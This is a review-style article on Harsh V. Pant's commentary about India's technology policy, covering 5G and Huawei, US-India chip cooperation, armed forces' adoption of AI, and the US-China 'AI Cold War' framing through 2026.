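# Harsh V. Pant on AI, technology competition and India's strategic posture

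## Career, institutions and first writing on technology, to 2022

Harsh V. Pant is a scholar of international relations and Vice President for Studies and Foreign Policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. His main subjects are Indian foreign policy and Asian security. From 2020 he also wrote about technology's role in power between states, first on Chinese equipment in Indian mobile networks and later on computer chips and artificial intelligence. Much of this work is short commentary, often co-written. A recurring theme is how India can gain from American and other foreign technology without joining a bloc.

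Pant holds two university posts in addition to his ORF role. He is honorary director of the Delhi School of Transnational Affairs at Delhi University, and he has a post at the King's India Institute in London whose title varies by source. King's College London's *Professor Harsh V Pant* lists him as Visiting Professor, while Observer Research Foundation's *Harsh V. Pant* and the author page at an American think tank, Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Harsh V. Pant*, list him as Professor of International Relations. Visiting Professor is the safer description because King's should be more reliable on its own appointments, although its page is slightly out of date and still shows an older ORF title.

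The books ORF lists for Pant cover Indian foreign, nuclear and defence policy. They include *New Directions in India's Foreign Policy*, *India's Nuclear Policy*, *The US Pivot and Indian Foreign Policy*, the *Handbook of Indian Defence Policy* and a book on India's troubles in Afghanistan. None is about technology. His King's page similarly gives his research interests as security studies, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the politics of South Asia. Pant came to AI from the study of rivalry between armed states. He asks who controls AI and to whom they can deny it, questions that scholars in that field have long asked about nuclear material.

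### The Observer Research Foundation

Pant writes for newspapers in several countries, including the Wall Street Journal and the Hindustan Times, but his position at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) probably matters more in New Delhi. DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* (2023) dates ORF to 1990 and names Reliance, one of India's richest industrial houses, as its funder. ORF began under the supervision of Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance, and the company has been by far its largest donor over the years, according to The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020). An earlier Caravan investigation, *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), traced both operational and financial ties between the two. ORF maintains that it is independent and publishes a declaration of contributions on its website. It also receives foreign money. The Hewlett Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* describes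 a grant to ORF's Cyber Initiative for staff, outside research and workshops.

ORF's link to the government runs through the foreign ministry. Since 2016 the two have jointly hosted and funded the Raisina Dialogue, an annual conference on geopolitics. Observer Research Foundation's *Raisina Dialogue 2022* (2022) names India's foreign secretary, the ministry's top official, among the hosts. S. Jaishankar became foreign minister in May 2019, and that September his son Dhruva joined ORF to direct its new American initiative. Two years earlier, while at Brookings India, Dhruva had told a reporter that a "firewall" separated his professional and personal lives, and that his father had never made a speech or appearance there. But The Caravan found that father and son both spoke at Raisina in January 2020, after Dhruva had moved to ORF. That month the minister also helped launch a book by ORF's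 president, Samir Saran. S. Jaishankar and Saran have since edited *Raisina Chronicles* (2024) together.

In 2023 the government suspended the foreign-funding licence of the Centre for Policy Research, an older think tank in the capital, which then went six months without paying salaries. Its lawyer told a court that it was being punished for dissent. DW noted that ORF came under no such pressure. Alok Bansal, a director of the India Foundation, another think tank close to the ruling party, replied that if ORF was the government's favourite, "it has been every government's favorite". That is a fair point about ORF's staying power, but it hardly shows independence from whoever is in office. Urvashi Sarkar, a journalist who studies Indian think tanks, said that they certainly influence public opinion but that nobody knows whether they influence policy.

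The same caution applies to Pant, whose position at ORF makes him a good guide to how officials in New Delhi reason but a less reliable one on whether their policies work. His articles are not government statements, and ORF prints a notice under its commentaries saying that the views are the authors' own.

ORF's second large forum is CyFy, which Lowy Institute's *Technology, Order and Disorder* describes as India's annual conference on cybersecurity and internet governance. Its sessions covered the military and political side of AI well before Pant wrote on the subject. The 2018 meeting had panels on AI policy and ethics and on algorithms in armed conflict. In October 2019, a session called "The GeoTech Wars" was about what smaller powers could do while major ones competed for technological supremacy. The October 2022 programme included evening sessions on semiconductors and on "Red Tech",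 meaning hardware, software and rules shaped by the Chinese Communist Party. Government ministers and Reliance executives spoke regularly at the conference.

Few records show Pant taking part in these forums up to 2022. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) report on Raisina 2021 lists a conversation between him and Augusto Santos Silva, then Portugal's foreign minister. His name does not appear in ORF's CyFy programmes for 2018 (*Agenda*), 2019 (*Agenda*) or 2022 (*Conform or #Cancel*). (The Pant listed in 2019 and 2022 is Lieutenant General Rajesh Pant, then the government's cyber security coordinator.) Harsh Pant headed ORF's Strategic Studies Programme in those years, while other people ran its technology work. His early views on technology are therefore found in his published writing.

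### Autonomy, alignment and dependence

Two ideas from Indian foreign policy, strategic autonomy and issue-based alignment, run through that writing. Strategic autonomy is India's tradition of working with several powers while keeping its decisions free of any alliance. It grew out of non-alignment, the Cold War policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet camp. In October 2017 the journal *Orbis* published Pant's article "The End of Non-Alignment?", in which he asked whether that older policy had run its course. Issue-based alignment means siding with a partner on one matter, such as chips, without siding with it on all. The two ideas are compatible in principle, since a state that picks its partners case by case still makes its own decisions. But if India sides with Washington on telecoms, then on chips, then on minerals, it may begin to look like a member of the American camp,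 whatever New Delhi calls the relationship.

The other two terms concern dependence. Compute usually means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. Export controls are a state's limits on selling goods or know-how abroad, including advanced chips. A country that cannot make such chips has to buy them from abroad, and another government's export controls can limit how much compute it gets. India was in a stronger position when buying telecoms equipment, the first technology Pant wrote about at length, because it could choose among several sellers and had to decide which to exclude.

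### The 5G question

The Indian government estimated that 5G, the generation of mobile network after 4G, could be worth more than $1 trillion to the country by 2035. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, offered the equipment for less than their competitors, but it raised security concerns because whoever supplies a network's equipment may be able to spy through it. American and Australian officials pointed to Huawei's opaque ownership, its closeness to the Communist Party and Chinese laws that require organisations to help state intelligence.

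In 2019 Donald Trump's administration pressed its partners to shut Huawei out. According to the Institute of South Asian Studies (2023), India was a key target because of its large market. India tried to keep good relations with both sides. Jaishankar called Huawei a "telecom issue" rather than a geopolitical one. That December the communications minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, said that anyone, including Huawei, could take part in India's 5G trials. Huawei reportedly offered a "no backdoor" agreement that would let India expel it if there was serious evidence of a security breach.

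Indian analysts disagreed about what to do next. A paper from the Observer Research Foundation argued that India must not let any Chinese firm take part in critical infrastructure, citing the long and disputed border. *5G, Huawei & Geopolitics*, from the Takshashila Institution, another Indian think tank, advised against an outright ban. It recommended tightly regulated Chinese participation, a published list of trusted governments and vendors, no heavy reliance on any single supplier, and using the size of India's market as leverage. Conditional entry works only if engineers can keep a distrusted supplier away from the sensitive parts of a network. The 2022 CyFy programme flatly denied that this was possible, on the ground that no line separates a network's "edge" from its "core".

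Pant and Tirkey (2020) chose neither course in *The 5G Question and India's Conundrum*, published in *Orbis* in September. Aarshi Tirkey, then at ORF, had surveyed other countries' decisions that May in *The 5G dilemma* (2020). The joint article covers the gap between the government and the telecoms industry over buying from China as relations with Beijing worsened. Pant and Tirkey grant that India's vacillation "may look indecisive", but suggest the delay may instead reflect a sophisticated outlook, given how divided the people concerned were. They endorse a cautious approach of "wait and watch".

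The argument has some merit. A large, uncommitted buyer can still win concessions and learn from the mistakes of those who moved early. But outsiders cannot distinguish shrewd waiting from indecision, and the argument would have suited almost any outcome. It would be stronger with evidence that New Delhi used the time, and there is some. After Prasad's announcement, the government set up two committees on Huawei, one under its principal scientific adviser and the other with members from the Home Affairs Ministry and the Intelligence Bureau. This shifted the emphasis of the review from science and diplomacy towards security.

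The committees did not settle the matter. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on the Himalayan border, and the Institute of South Asian Studies believes this clash forced a rethink. India banned 59 Chinese apps that month and 47 more in July, and by August new rules barred Chinese equipment from the government-owned telecoms network, according to a 2021 opinion article in the *South China Morning Post*, *With Huawei all but banished from India*. The government had therefore already excluded Chinese equipment from its own network when *Orbis* published the case for waiting.

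On 4 May 2021, the telecoms department approved 5G trials by four operators (Bharti Airtel, Reliance Jio, Vodafone Idea and MTNL) with equipment makers that included Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and C-DOT, India's state-owned telecoms developer. Chanakya Forum's *China unhappy over exclusion of its companies from 5G trials in India* (2021) quotes the department's statement. The list did not include Huawei or ZTE, the other big Chinese supplier. The Institute of South Asian Studies calls this a ban. Pant, writing the same month, said more precisely that India had not banned the Chinese firms outright but had left them off the list, and that press reports suggested formal procurement rules would follow by June.

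Reliance, ORF's largest donor, owns one of those four operators, so it had a direct commercial interest in the first technology question that Pant took up. That interest is not evidence that the company steered the answer, and ORF does not seem to have enforced a single position, since one ORF paper demanded exclusion while two ORF authors defended delay.

Pant commented on the decision in *Foreign Policy*, and ORF republished the piece on 19 May with Tirkey credited as contributor. Its tone differs from that of the *Orbis* article, which found possible sophistication in India's hesitation. In *India Draws a Line in the 5G Sand*, Pant (2021) treats ambiguity as a bargaining chip that India had held as the world's second-largest market by number of phone users, and was now ready to give up. He calls Galwan "a decisive turning point" and treats India's growing technology partnerships with Australia,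 the European Union and the United States as a secondary factor. One of his examples is the working group on critical and emerging technologies (governments' label for fields such as AI, semiconductors and advanced telecoms that bear on security), which the Quad of Australia, India, Japan and the United States had agreed to set up in March 2021. Pant argues that the more India works with these powers, the more their choices on major technologies will converge.

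Pant mostly reports and forecasts here, and does not set out what India should do. He describes a government that "appears ready to be clear and decisive" and a tilt towards the West that is "becoming more pronounced". His account of the causes is convincing because the dates support it. His forecast of convergence is less convincing. One would expect a country that aligns issue by issue to refuse Huawei after a deadly border fight, and it can do so for its own reasons without drawing closer to Washington on anything else. Pant also expected India's choice to sway other undecided countries, but named none. The South China Morning Post article warned of long delays to 5G and "huge economic and technological costs". Pant does not estimate what excluding Huawei would cost Indian operators, whose finances he describes as troubled.

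## 2023 and 2024: partnership with the United States and the Quad, and technology for India's armed forces

After excluding Chinese equipment from its 5G trials, India still needed partners for the technologies it could not yet build alone. Its main arrangement with Washington was the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which Joe Biden and Narendra Modi announced in May 2022 and their officials launched in January 2023. In 2023 and 2024, Pant argued for the wider partnership with the United States and separately examined how little new technology had reached India's armed forces.

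### How iCET worked

The two countries' national security councils ran iCET, with support from the State Department and India's foreign ministry. It covered AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology, space, defence, telecoms, critical minerals and clean energy. In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) credit this unusual leadership with giving the initiative some agility. Offices so close to a head of government can pursue a tax ruling and a subsidy at the same time, even when different ministries handle them.

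The clearest early result was a chip plant in Gujarat, which the American memory-chip maker Micron began building in September 2023, three months after Biden and Modi welcomed the plan in a joint statement. The plant is for assembling and testing chips, a later and less demanding stage than fabricating them. Micron committed $825 million of the $2.75 billion cost. Indian taxpayers covered the rest, about 70 per cent, through incentives from the Gujarat government and India's national semiconductor programme. That came to about $385,000 for each of the 5,000 direct jobs projected in the joint statement.

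Indian officials settled Micron's future tax treatment in under six months, when comparable agreements can take six years. Micron also had its own reasons to come to India. In May 2023 China's internet regulator had claimed that the company's chips carried serious security risks, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari believe this pushed Micron to spread its production.

Two other American firms made smaller commitments. Lam Research offered to train 60,000 Indian engineers on software that simulates a chip factory, and expected to reach about 2,800 students in 2024. Applied Materials promised a $400 million engineering centre and commissioned its first phase that March.

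Chaudhuri and Bhandari conclude that iCET "is delivering", but acknowledge that this is hard to establish. Officials pad joint statements, several of the deals are older than iCET, and nobody can tell which would have gone ahead without it. Chaudhuri and Bhandari had also spent two years in meetings with the people who designed and ran the initiative, a method they call "participant observation", so they are well informed but perhaps a little generous. Even so, they report that there was talk of "iCET fatigue", that there were more goals than there was capacity to meet, and that senior congressional staff asked what more India could do in return.

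### Partnership as a route to autonomy

Pant set out his view of the relationship in a volume of ten essays that ORF and the *Global Policy* journal published in 2024. In *Aligned but Autonomous*, Pant and Lall (2024) write that New Delhi tried to protect its strategic autonomy during the Cold War by avoiding close partnerships, but that its policymakers now align with other countries issue by issue and see strong partnerships as a way to increase that autonomy.

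This describes Indian policy, though the two clearly approve of it. Their advice is mostly for Washington. They argue that the American system of Cold War alliances, with the United States at the hub and each ally on a spoke, no longer suits a region where China is rising and a partner as important as India may never sign a treaty. Looser coalitions will be needed instead, and these require "shedding older inhibitions about sharing critical technologies". In other words, the United States should give India technology that it has usually kept for allies, without expecting an alliance in exchange.

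Vivek Lall has an interest in that advice. He is chief executive of General Atomics Global Corporation, part of the American group that makes Predator drones. Such a company gains when Washington shares military technology more freely. The volume lists his position under the introduction.

Whether partnership increases India's autonomy depends on what India would keep if its partner stopped cooperating. Engineers trained by Lam Research would keep their skills, but a government that grants a licence to buy advanced chips can also withdraw it. The Micron plant falls in between, because it gives India experience in one stage of chipmaking while the technology and the customers belong to an American company. Pant and Lall treat partnership as good for autonomy in general, and their argument would be stronger if it separated these cases.

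Pant and Lall also say that a "singular strategic logic", the need to balance China, drives the two democracies together. The Carnegie India paper describes aims that differ more. Some people in Washington wanted to know whether India could help the United States win a technology race with China, while India mainly wanted economic development and a start in advanced manufacturing. Both countries can support a chip plant while these aims overlap. They have less reason to agree on how far India should restrict its dealings with China, or on how much technology the United States should transfer before India offers anything comparable.

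The introduction is weakest on politics. It gives Modi personally most of the credit for the improvement, and contrasts his energy with the "apathy" of the previous government. One of its examples is a military logistics agreement that Washington proposed in 2006 and India agreed to sign only in 2016. But the introduction also mentions the civil nuclear pact of 2005, which came under an earlier prime minister, and says that every Indian government since the Cold War had wanted closer ties.

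They also quote S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, calling the relationship "proofed against political check", and add that every challenge in it now seems capable of becoming an opportunity. Donald Trump's second administration soon tested that confidence.

### What Pant expected of the Quad

The 2024 volume is consistent with Pant's 2021 forecast that work in the Quad would bring its four members' technology choices closer together. In their summary of Trisha Ray's chapter, Pant and Lall say that technology cooperation has advanced between India and the United States and through the Quad, because American trade restrictions and India's quarrel with China have given both countries reason to depend less on Chinese supplies.

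Pant returned to the Quad when its leaders met in Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024. Pant (2024), in *Quad Summit 2024*, written shortly before the meeting, sees a "steady evolution" since Biden hosted the first in-person summit in 2021, but acknowledges that the four countries had postponed summits. A few days later, Pant (2024), in *Navigating Global Challenges*, first published in the newspaper Mint, makes the bolder argument that the Quad has set the strategic agenda in the Indo-Pacific since 2017. He thinks its return a decade after it failed in 2007 shows a structural need, and that governments would have had to create something like the Quad if it did not exist. In another commentary, *The Quad has defied critics*, Pant contrasts support for the young grouping with a multilateral order "collapsing under the weight of its own contradictions".

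China's rise gives the Quad's four members a lasting reason to meet, but the ten-year gap in their meetings suggests that this reason is not enough when a government loses interest. The Quad's survival also provides little evidence about chips or telecoms. The new initiatives that CSIS's *Experts React* (2024) highlights from the Wilmington summit concern maritime security, health and logistics. The Economist, in an extract reproduced in ORF America's *In the News* (2024), described a deliberately softer Quad that hoped to win over sceptical governments in the region.

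The same extract mentions one substantial technology project, a programme to make semiconductors for military use in India. Dhruva Jaishankar of ORF America called such projects "defence-adjacent". But Indian and American officials had already emphasised chips for defence at their iCET review that June, so the project was probably due at least partly to bilateral cooperation. In this period, bilateral cooperation seems to have been more productive for hard technology than the Quad.

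### The diagnosis of India's armed forces

Pant was interested in military modernisation before he wrote about AI. He edited the second edition of *The Routledge Handbook of Indian Defence Policy* (2020) and co-wrote two of its chapters, one with Yogesh Joshi on India and the changing nature of war, the other with Frank O'Donnell on the national security apparatus. Their subtitles, "Gradual Incrementalism?" and "Persisting Structural Deficiencies", indicate that both chapters are critical. Kartik Bommakanti, who became Pant's main co-author on military technology, wrote the chapter on cyber defence.

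In a late 2020 magazine article on disruptive technology, Pant and Anant Singh Mann warned that China and Pakistan were drawing closer and that Pakistan might deliberately pass such technology to the armed groups it backs. Their advice that Indian planners "think out of the box" was vague, but the threat they described was specific, and it came up again in 2026.

In *Towards the Integration of Emerging Technologies in India's Armed Forces*, an ORF occasional paper from February 2023, Pant and Bommakanti examine AI, cyber technology and quantum technology in the three services. They find that all three services understand the importance of these technologies but have developed them unevenly. In an undated book chapter on the same subject, in *Emerging Technologies and India's National Security*, they write that cyber technology was the furthest along and quantum technology the least. In AI,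 they rank the Navy first, the Air Force second and the Army "a distant third".

The Navy had opened a laboratory for AI and large-scale data analysis in 2020, formed a core group to hold AI projects to their deadlines, and was applying AI to the combat system of India's home-built aircraft carrier. Neither of the other services could match its in-house engineering organisation. The Air Force wanted AI for monitoring threats, combining intelligence and supporting decisions. Its then chief, Rakesh Bhadauria, doubted whether anyone could teach a machine the strategy of air combat.

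The clearest example of the Army's trouble is its Battle Management System. The plan was to give every soldier a handheld computer and link infantry, tanks and headquarters in a single picture of the battlefield, so that anyone who spotted a target could immediately alert a unit able to hit it. The project missed a 2012 deadline, and in 2018 the Army dropped it without field tests because its leaders thought the cost, about 30 billion rupees, was prohibitive. According to Pant and Bommakanti, this left the Army dependent on voice communication when it needed to transmit data.

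In addition to funding problems, all three services lacked data scientists. The Army's information systems directorate relied on officers on short postings who had little or no expertise. The Army's technology board had achieved little with outside researchers, although India's leading technical institutes were keen to help.

This is Pant's most concrete work on AI, and the account of what held the Army back is persuasive. The ranking of the services is less convincing, because much of the evidence consists of new laboratories, agreements and statements by serving or retired officers, which show effort better than results. The chapter also uses the term AI too broadly. It treats surveillance drones as an early form of AI and classes the Predator as a lethal autonomous weapon. Human crews fly the Predator from the ground and decide when it fires, so a service could own many such aircraft and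 have hardly any AI.

Pant and Bommakanti also reported that the government had abandoned a $3 billion purchase of 30 Predators from General Atomics to develop the capability at home. India later reversed that decision and signed a contract for the drones in October 2024. That outcome fits the case for partnership Pant made with Lall better than it fits the self-reliance he had described with Bommakanti.

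### The comparison with China, and the proposals

Pant and Bommakanti attribute China's lead mainly to law and organisation, citing its National Security Law of 2015, its National Intelligence Law of 2017, its national AI plan and its policy of fusing civilian and military research. India, by contrast, had no law on AI and no legal definition of it, only two government roadmaps from 2018. They claim that China's measures have "ensured complete compliance and coordination" among all Chinese entities, but a list of statutes can't prove that. Readers learn much from the comparison about how Beijing controls data and companies, but little about which AI systems Chinese forces use or how well they work. Indian planners would need to know about those systems to judge how far behind India is.

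They therefore propose that the Army put its Corps of Signals, which has most of its computing expertise, in charge of AI research. They want the Navy's AI projects to come from within the service, because outsiders are less able to see where AI would be useful. At the national level, they recommend that India study DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in particular its prize competitions. DARPA works with universities and companies on technology with both military and civilian uses. Its reliance on outsiders is in some tension with the advice to the Navy. The two approaches are compatible if officers define the problems and civilians compete to solve them, but the chapter does not make this explicit.

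The legal proposals are more contentious. Pant and Bommakanti want a cyber security act that would let the government respond to an attack, and mount its own offensive operations, without declaring a national emergency. That is sensible in itself, because emergency powers are a crude answer to a computer intrusion. They also say the government must "retain the power to protect cyber forces without having to explain itself". In the same chapter, they warn that facial recognition and drones give the state new means of surveillance, with consequences for free expression and assembly, but they suggest no court or parliamentary body to check the power they would grant.

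### After the conflict of May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan-based militants and in May struck targets inside Pakistan. The strikes, which India called Operation Sindoor, began four days of fighting with missiles, aircraft and drones. Pant and Manoj Joshi edited a book on the campaign, *Operation Sindoor: India Defines a "New Normal"*. Walter Ladwig of King's College London wrote the chapter on the battlefield, and its judgements are his, not Pant's.

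Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, finds that India's layered air defences blunted Pakistan's missiles and drones, although low-flying drones strained both radars and gunners. On the first night, however, India struck without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences, apparently to limit escalation, and open-source evidence suggests that it lost at least two fighters. One explanation is that Pakistani jets kept their radars silent while a surveillance aircraft guided their missiles over a data link. Other accounts attribute the losses to missiles fired from the ground.

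If the data-link explanation is right, Pakistan had the kind of connection between sensor and weapon that the Indian Army gave up in 2018. India's air defences had such connections too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) singles out the integrated air defence system as a success of the campaign and ranks networking platforms as a greater need than surveillance, which supports Pant and Bommakanti's emphasis on networks. But Carnegie also found that old air defence guns, which India still had only because it was slow to replace them, were a cheap way to counter small drones. None of this evidence separates AI's contribution from that of good radars and reliable communications.

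The Army has partly caught up. Ranjan (2026), in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, counts Akashteer, the Army's automated air defence control system, among the successes of the campaign, and says the defence ministry's innovation programme has about 650 contracts with startups. The Tribune's *Operation Sindoor accelerated indigenous drone development and counter-measures* reports that in the following year India sped up work on drones and defences against them, and built a large training network. Rana (2026), in *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare*, reports that by September 2026 the Air Force had a roadmap setting out for domestic industry which unmanned aircraft it wanted.

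Progress on AI itself has been slower. An August 2026 brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) says that the forces are "gradually integrating" AI into surveillance, intelligence analysis and battlefield management. Subimal Bhattacharjee, who moderated the Army's panel at the AI summit in New Delhi that February, wrote in NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers?* that India has a Defence AI Council and a dedicated project agency, but that procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a fear of risk hold them back. Open Magazine's *Drones, Missiles and Air Defence* (2026) reports that in November the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, was still calling for faster adoption of technology.

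The most ambitious step so far came on 27 October 2026, when the three services' joint headquarters signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Sarvam will build AI applications for operations, training and decision support, and all three services will have access to the same underlying models. Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) adds that the work includes finding targets and combining data from many sensors, with humans overseeing operational decisions. Lessons from one service's projects are meant to inform the next.

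Shared models could reduce the unevenness that Pant and Bommakanti described, but this approach relies on an outside company, whereas they wanted the Navy's projects to grow from within. The agreement is still a memorandum of understanding, and the services have yet to show what they can field under it. India also depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips, which limits the promise of AI "built in India and deployed on sovereign infrastructure". Human oversight also needs defining. Bhattacharjee asked who is responsible when a commander follows a machine's recommendation to strike, and wrote that Indian doctrine had not fully dealt with such questions.

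On 18 September 2026 a Turkish company agreed to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones over three years, with provision for local assembly. In *Beyond Conventional War*, Hasnain, a retired general who once commanded Indian troops in Kashmir, fears that cheap drones could aid irregular and proxy warfare there. Pant and Mann raised much the same danger in 2020, although they had China in mind as Pakistan's partner.

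## 2025 and 2026: the contest between the United States and China, and India's place in it

Pant's main co-author on the technology contest between Washington and Beijing was Kalpit Mankikar, a China specialist at ORF. In December 2023 they published "The Year That Exposed Chinese Vulnerabilities", a commentary that ORF files under semiconductors. Its title reflects their view of China at the time. A year later they were more concerned with India's vulnerabilities. An October 2024 agreement on border patrols had ended a four-year standoff between India and China in the Himalayas, at least for the time being. Pant and Mankikar responded in *Balancing the Dragon* that economic dependence would still leave New Delhi "forever vulnerable" to Beijing.

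### Chips, minerals and an opening for India

In mid-January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, Pant and Mankikar described the contest in *Impending showdown in China-US techno-sphere* (2025), written for the Hindustan Times. IMPRI also carries the full text, as *Rising Conflict in the China-US Tech Landscape*. They begin with Tencent, the social media and gaming company, and CATL, a battery maker, which the United States had just designated as Chinese military companies. The designation put both on a list, required by American law, of firms that may be helping Beijing turn civilian technology to military use. Being listed does not bring immediate sanctions, but Pant and Mankikar expected it to deter investors and hamper the companies' plans in America. Shares in both companies had already fallen.

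The chip controls that Joe Biden's administration introduced in December 2024 were more serious. They applied to Chinese chipmakers and to the makers of chip equipment and design software. They also restricted memory chips used for AI and extended to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The administration also blacklisted private equity firms that had invested in China's technology sector. Pant and Mankikar see this as an attempt to hit the secondary links in China's supply chain. The method is efficient because chip factories depend on specialised machines and software from few suppliers. If a government can stop those suppliers from selling to a rival, the rival will find it much harder to replace the finished chips it can no longer buy.

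Beijing could exploit bottlenecks too. Days after Trump's election victory, it restricted exports of tungsten, graphite, magnesium and aluminium alloys, citing their civilian and military uses. It then announced plans to limit exports of know-how for making lithium-ion batteries and extracting gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. Pant and Mankikar cite a European Union study that put China's share of tungsten extraction and processing above 80 per cent, and its share of magnesium production near 90 per cent. These shares are a better guide to how much damage a cut-off could do at first than to how long the damage would last, since high prices encourage other countries to open mines and refineries.

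Pant and Mankikar see an opening for India in two possible American responses. Trump might impose tariffs on industries in which Chinese overcapacity was hurting local manufacturers, or Washington might invest in supply chains that excluded China. Either would create demand for factories elsewhere, and they describe India as "emerging as a close partner" of the United States. They advise only that New Delhi closely follow the debate on economic security and the pressure to restructure world trade.

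They were right about the supply chains. Eleven months later Washington launched a coalition much like the one they had described, although it initially left India out. They did not foresee how hard Trump's tariffs would hit India, and they said little about India's dependence on China, which they had raised a few weeks earlier. USIP's *How Vulnerable Is India to Chinese Economic Coercion?* lists electronics, solar power and pharmaceuticals among the industries that rely on Chinese imports, and notes that Beijing has already restricted the transfer of high-tech manufacturing out of China. An Indian factory that wins orders away from a Chinese competitor may still need Chinese parts and machines. Pant and Mankikar returned to the subject on 24 March 2025 with "Trading in Security", another commentary that ORF files under semiconductors.

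### "Not imitation but calibration"

Pant's fullest statement on AI came a year later, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In *The Great AI Race*, an NDTV opinion article dated 17 February, Pant (2026) writes that AI has moved to the centre of strategic competition, much as nuclear technology did in the Cold War. He says power now rests more on data, computing power, talent and better algorithms than on oil or territory, so control of cloud services, chip supply chains and technical standards determines a country's digital sovereignty.

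The United States and China dominate this competition. Washington sees technological leadership as the basis of its global position, and Beijing sees it as central to national rejuvenation. Pant takes chip export controls and investment limits as signs of a wider separation that "resembles a digital Cold War". He fears this separation could produce two parallel AI ecosystems, one relatively open and governed by rules, the other centralised and built around surveillance. Europe would struggle for autonomy, and much of the Global South could end up on the margins.

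Pant argues that India must avoid drifting into dependence but cannot match American or Chinese spending. He writes that "the task, therefore, is not imitation but calibration." He says India should draw on its digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as identity and payments), its data and its skilled people. It needs like-minded partners for the most advanced technology, but Pant expects its alignment to remain "issue-based rather than absolute".

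The premise about spending is sound. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, draws a similar conclusion from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, finding that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries but that this does not force them to depend on the United States or China. But calibration is barely a policy unless it specifies what to build, buy and do without, and Pant does not specify this. He also does not explain how India would turn its assets into leverage, which he rightly calls the real challenge. Micron, for example, credits its Indian engineers with nearly 2,000 patents since 2019, which shows how much talent India has, but Micron is an American company and decides how to use that talent.

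### Is AI like nuclear technology?

Pant's comparison is a good description of how governments rank AI. American and Chinese officials both treat AI as vital to national security and use export controls to protect their position. The comparison is a less helpful guide to what a state can control.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews 62 academic publications along with major policy documents. Some of this literature stresses that, compared with nuclear power and missiles, AI has many more uses, is already part of daily life, has unknown future uses and, as a digital technology, is harder to confine to one territory. Inspectors who can count warheads and monitor enrichment plants have no comparable way to count copies of an AI model.

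Compute is the main exception, because advanced chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. A state can withhold them much as nuclear suppliers withhold material and equipment. Pant obscures this by listing computing power among AI's "intangibles", although he later points out that AI hardware depends on lithium, cobalt and rare earths. Even chip controls are sometimes evaded. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some leading American models of the time. According to He and Heeks, Washington believes the company got around the controls through earlier purchases, shell companies and data centres in countries the rules did not cover.

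The comparison also fits poorly with Pant's advice. India built its own nuclear weapons, and relying on another country's would have required the kind of alliance it had always refused. If AI were similar in this respect, India would have to build its own frontier models whatever the cost. But a country can gain a great deal from AI that others developed, and can build some parts while buying the rest, which is largely why the case for calibration is strong.

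### Open and closed systems

Pant's division between an open ecosystem and a centralised one has a similar problem, because the Chinese company DeepSeek offers a model that is in one respect more open than most of the leading American ones. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, and Beijing praised the company's "innovative, open, sharing approach". An Indian company with enough chips can run such a model on its own machines, adapt it and keep its data at home. The leading American developers mostly sell access to models on servers they control, and they can withdraw that access, which matters to a country worried about dependence.

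Pant probably means political openness, that is, whether courts, journalists and voters can hold the people in charge of AI to account. His contrast is much stronger in that sense. He and Heeks report that some analysts count censorship and tight government control among the constraints on Chinese AI, and a developer who trains a model under those rules may pass their effects on to users abroad. But Pant had also warned, with Bommakanti, about India's use of facial recognition and drones for surveillance.

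The distinction between the two meanings of openness matters because a country can combine technology from different suppliers. It can run a Chinese model on American chips in a domestic data centre. The US government can refuse to supply the chips, but neither it nor the Chinese government can easily recall a model that people have already downloaded. The separation Pant describes has therefore gone much further in hardware than in models.

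### The "AI Cold War" debate

He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI Cold War" to a 2018 article in *Wired*. Critics of the idea say it exaggerates China's strength. One source in the review counts 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and only 15 from China, and another cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the first Cold War, both of which proved imaginary. Critics also ask who benefits from the idea, since American technology companies can cite China when arguing against regulation and defence contractors can cite it when seeking public money. The worst danger is that the rhetoric becomes self-fulfilling. Even without war, it could damage joint research and cooperation on safety, and push other countries to choose a side.

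He and Heeks add that AI is more widely distributed than a story about two superpowers suggests. The countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together exceed China in AI firms' patents and market value.

Some of this evidence is out of date, because the count of models predates R1, which weakened the argument that China was far behind. A claim can also be true even if a company profits from it. But American controls affect third countries whether or not anyone believes in a cold war, and this is the best reply to the critics. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies, explains that India's place in the second tier capped its imports of graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train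 AI, and hindered its efforts to train large models. India faced this limit even though it had not sided with China. The combined patents of dozens of countries would not have helped, because they did not give India a third supplier of the same chips. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, is concerned about the costs of the race but agrees that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

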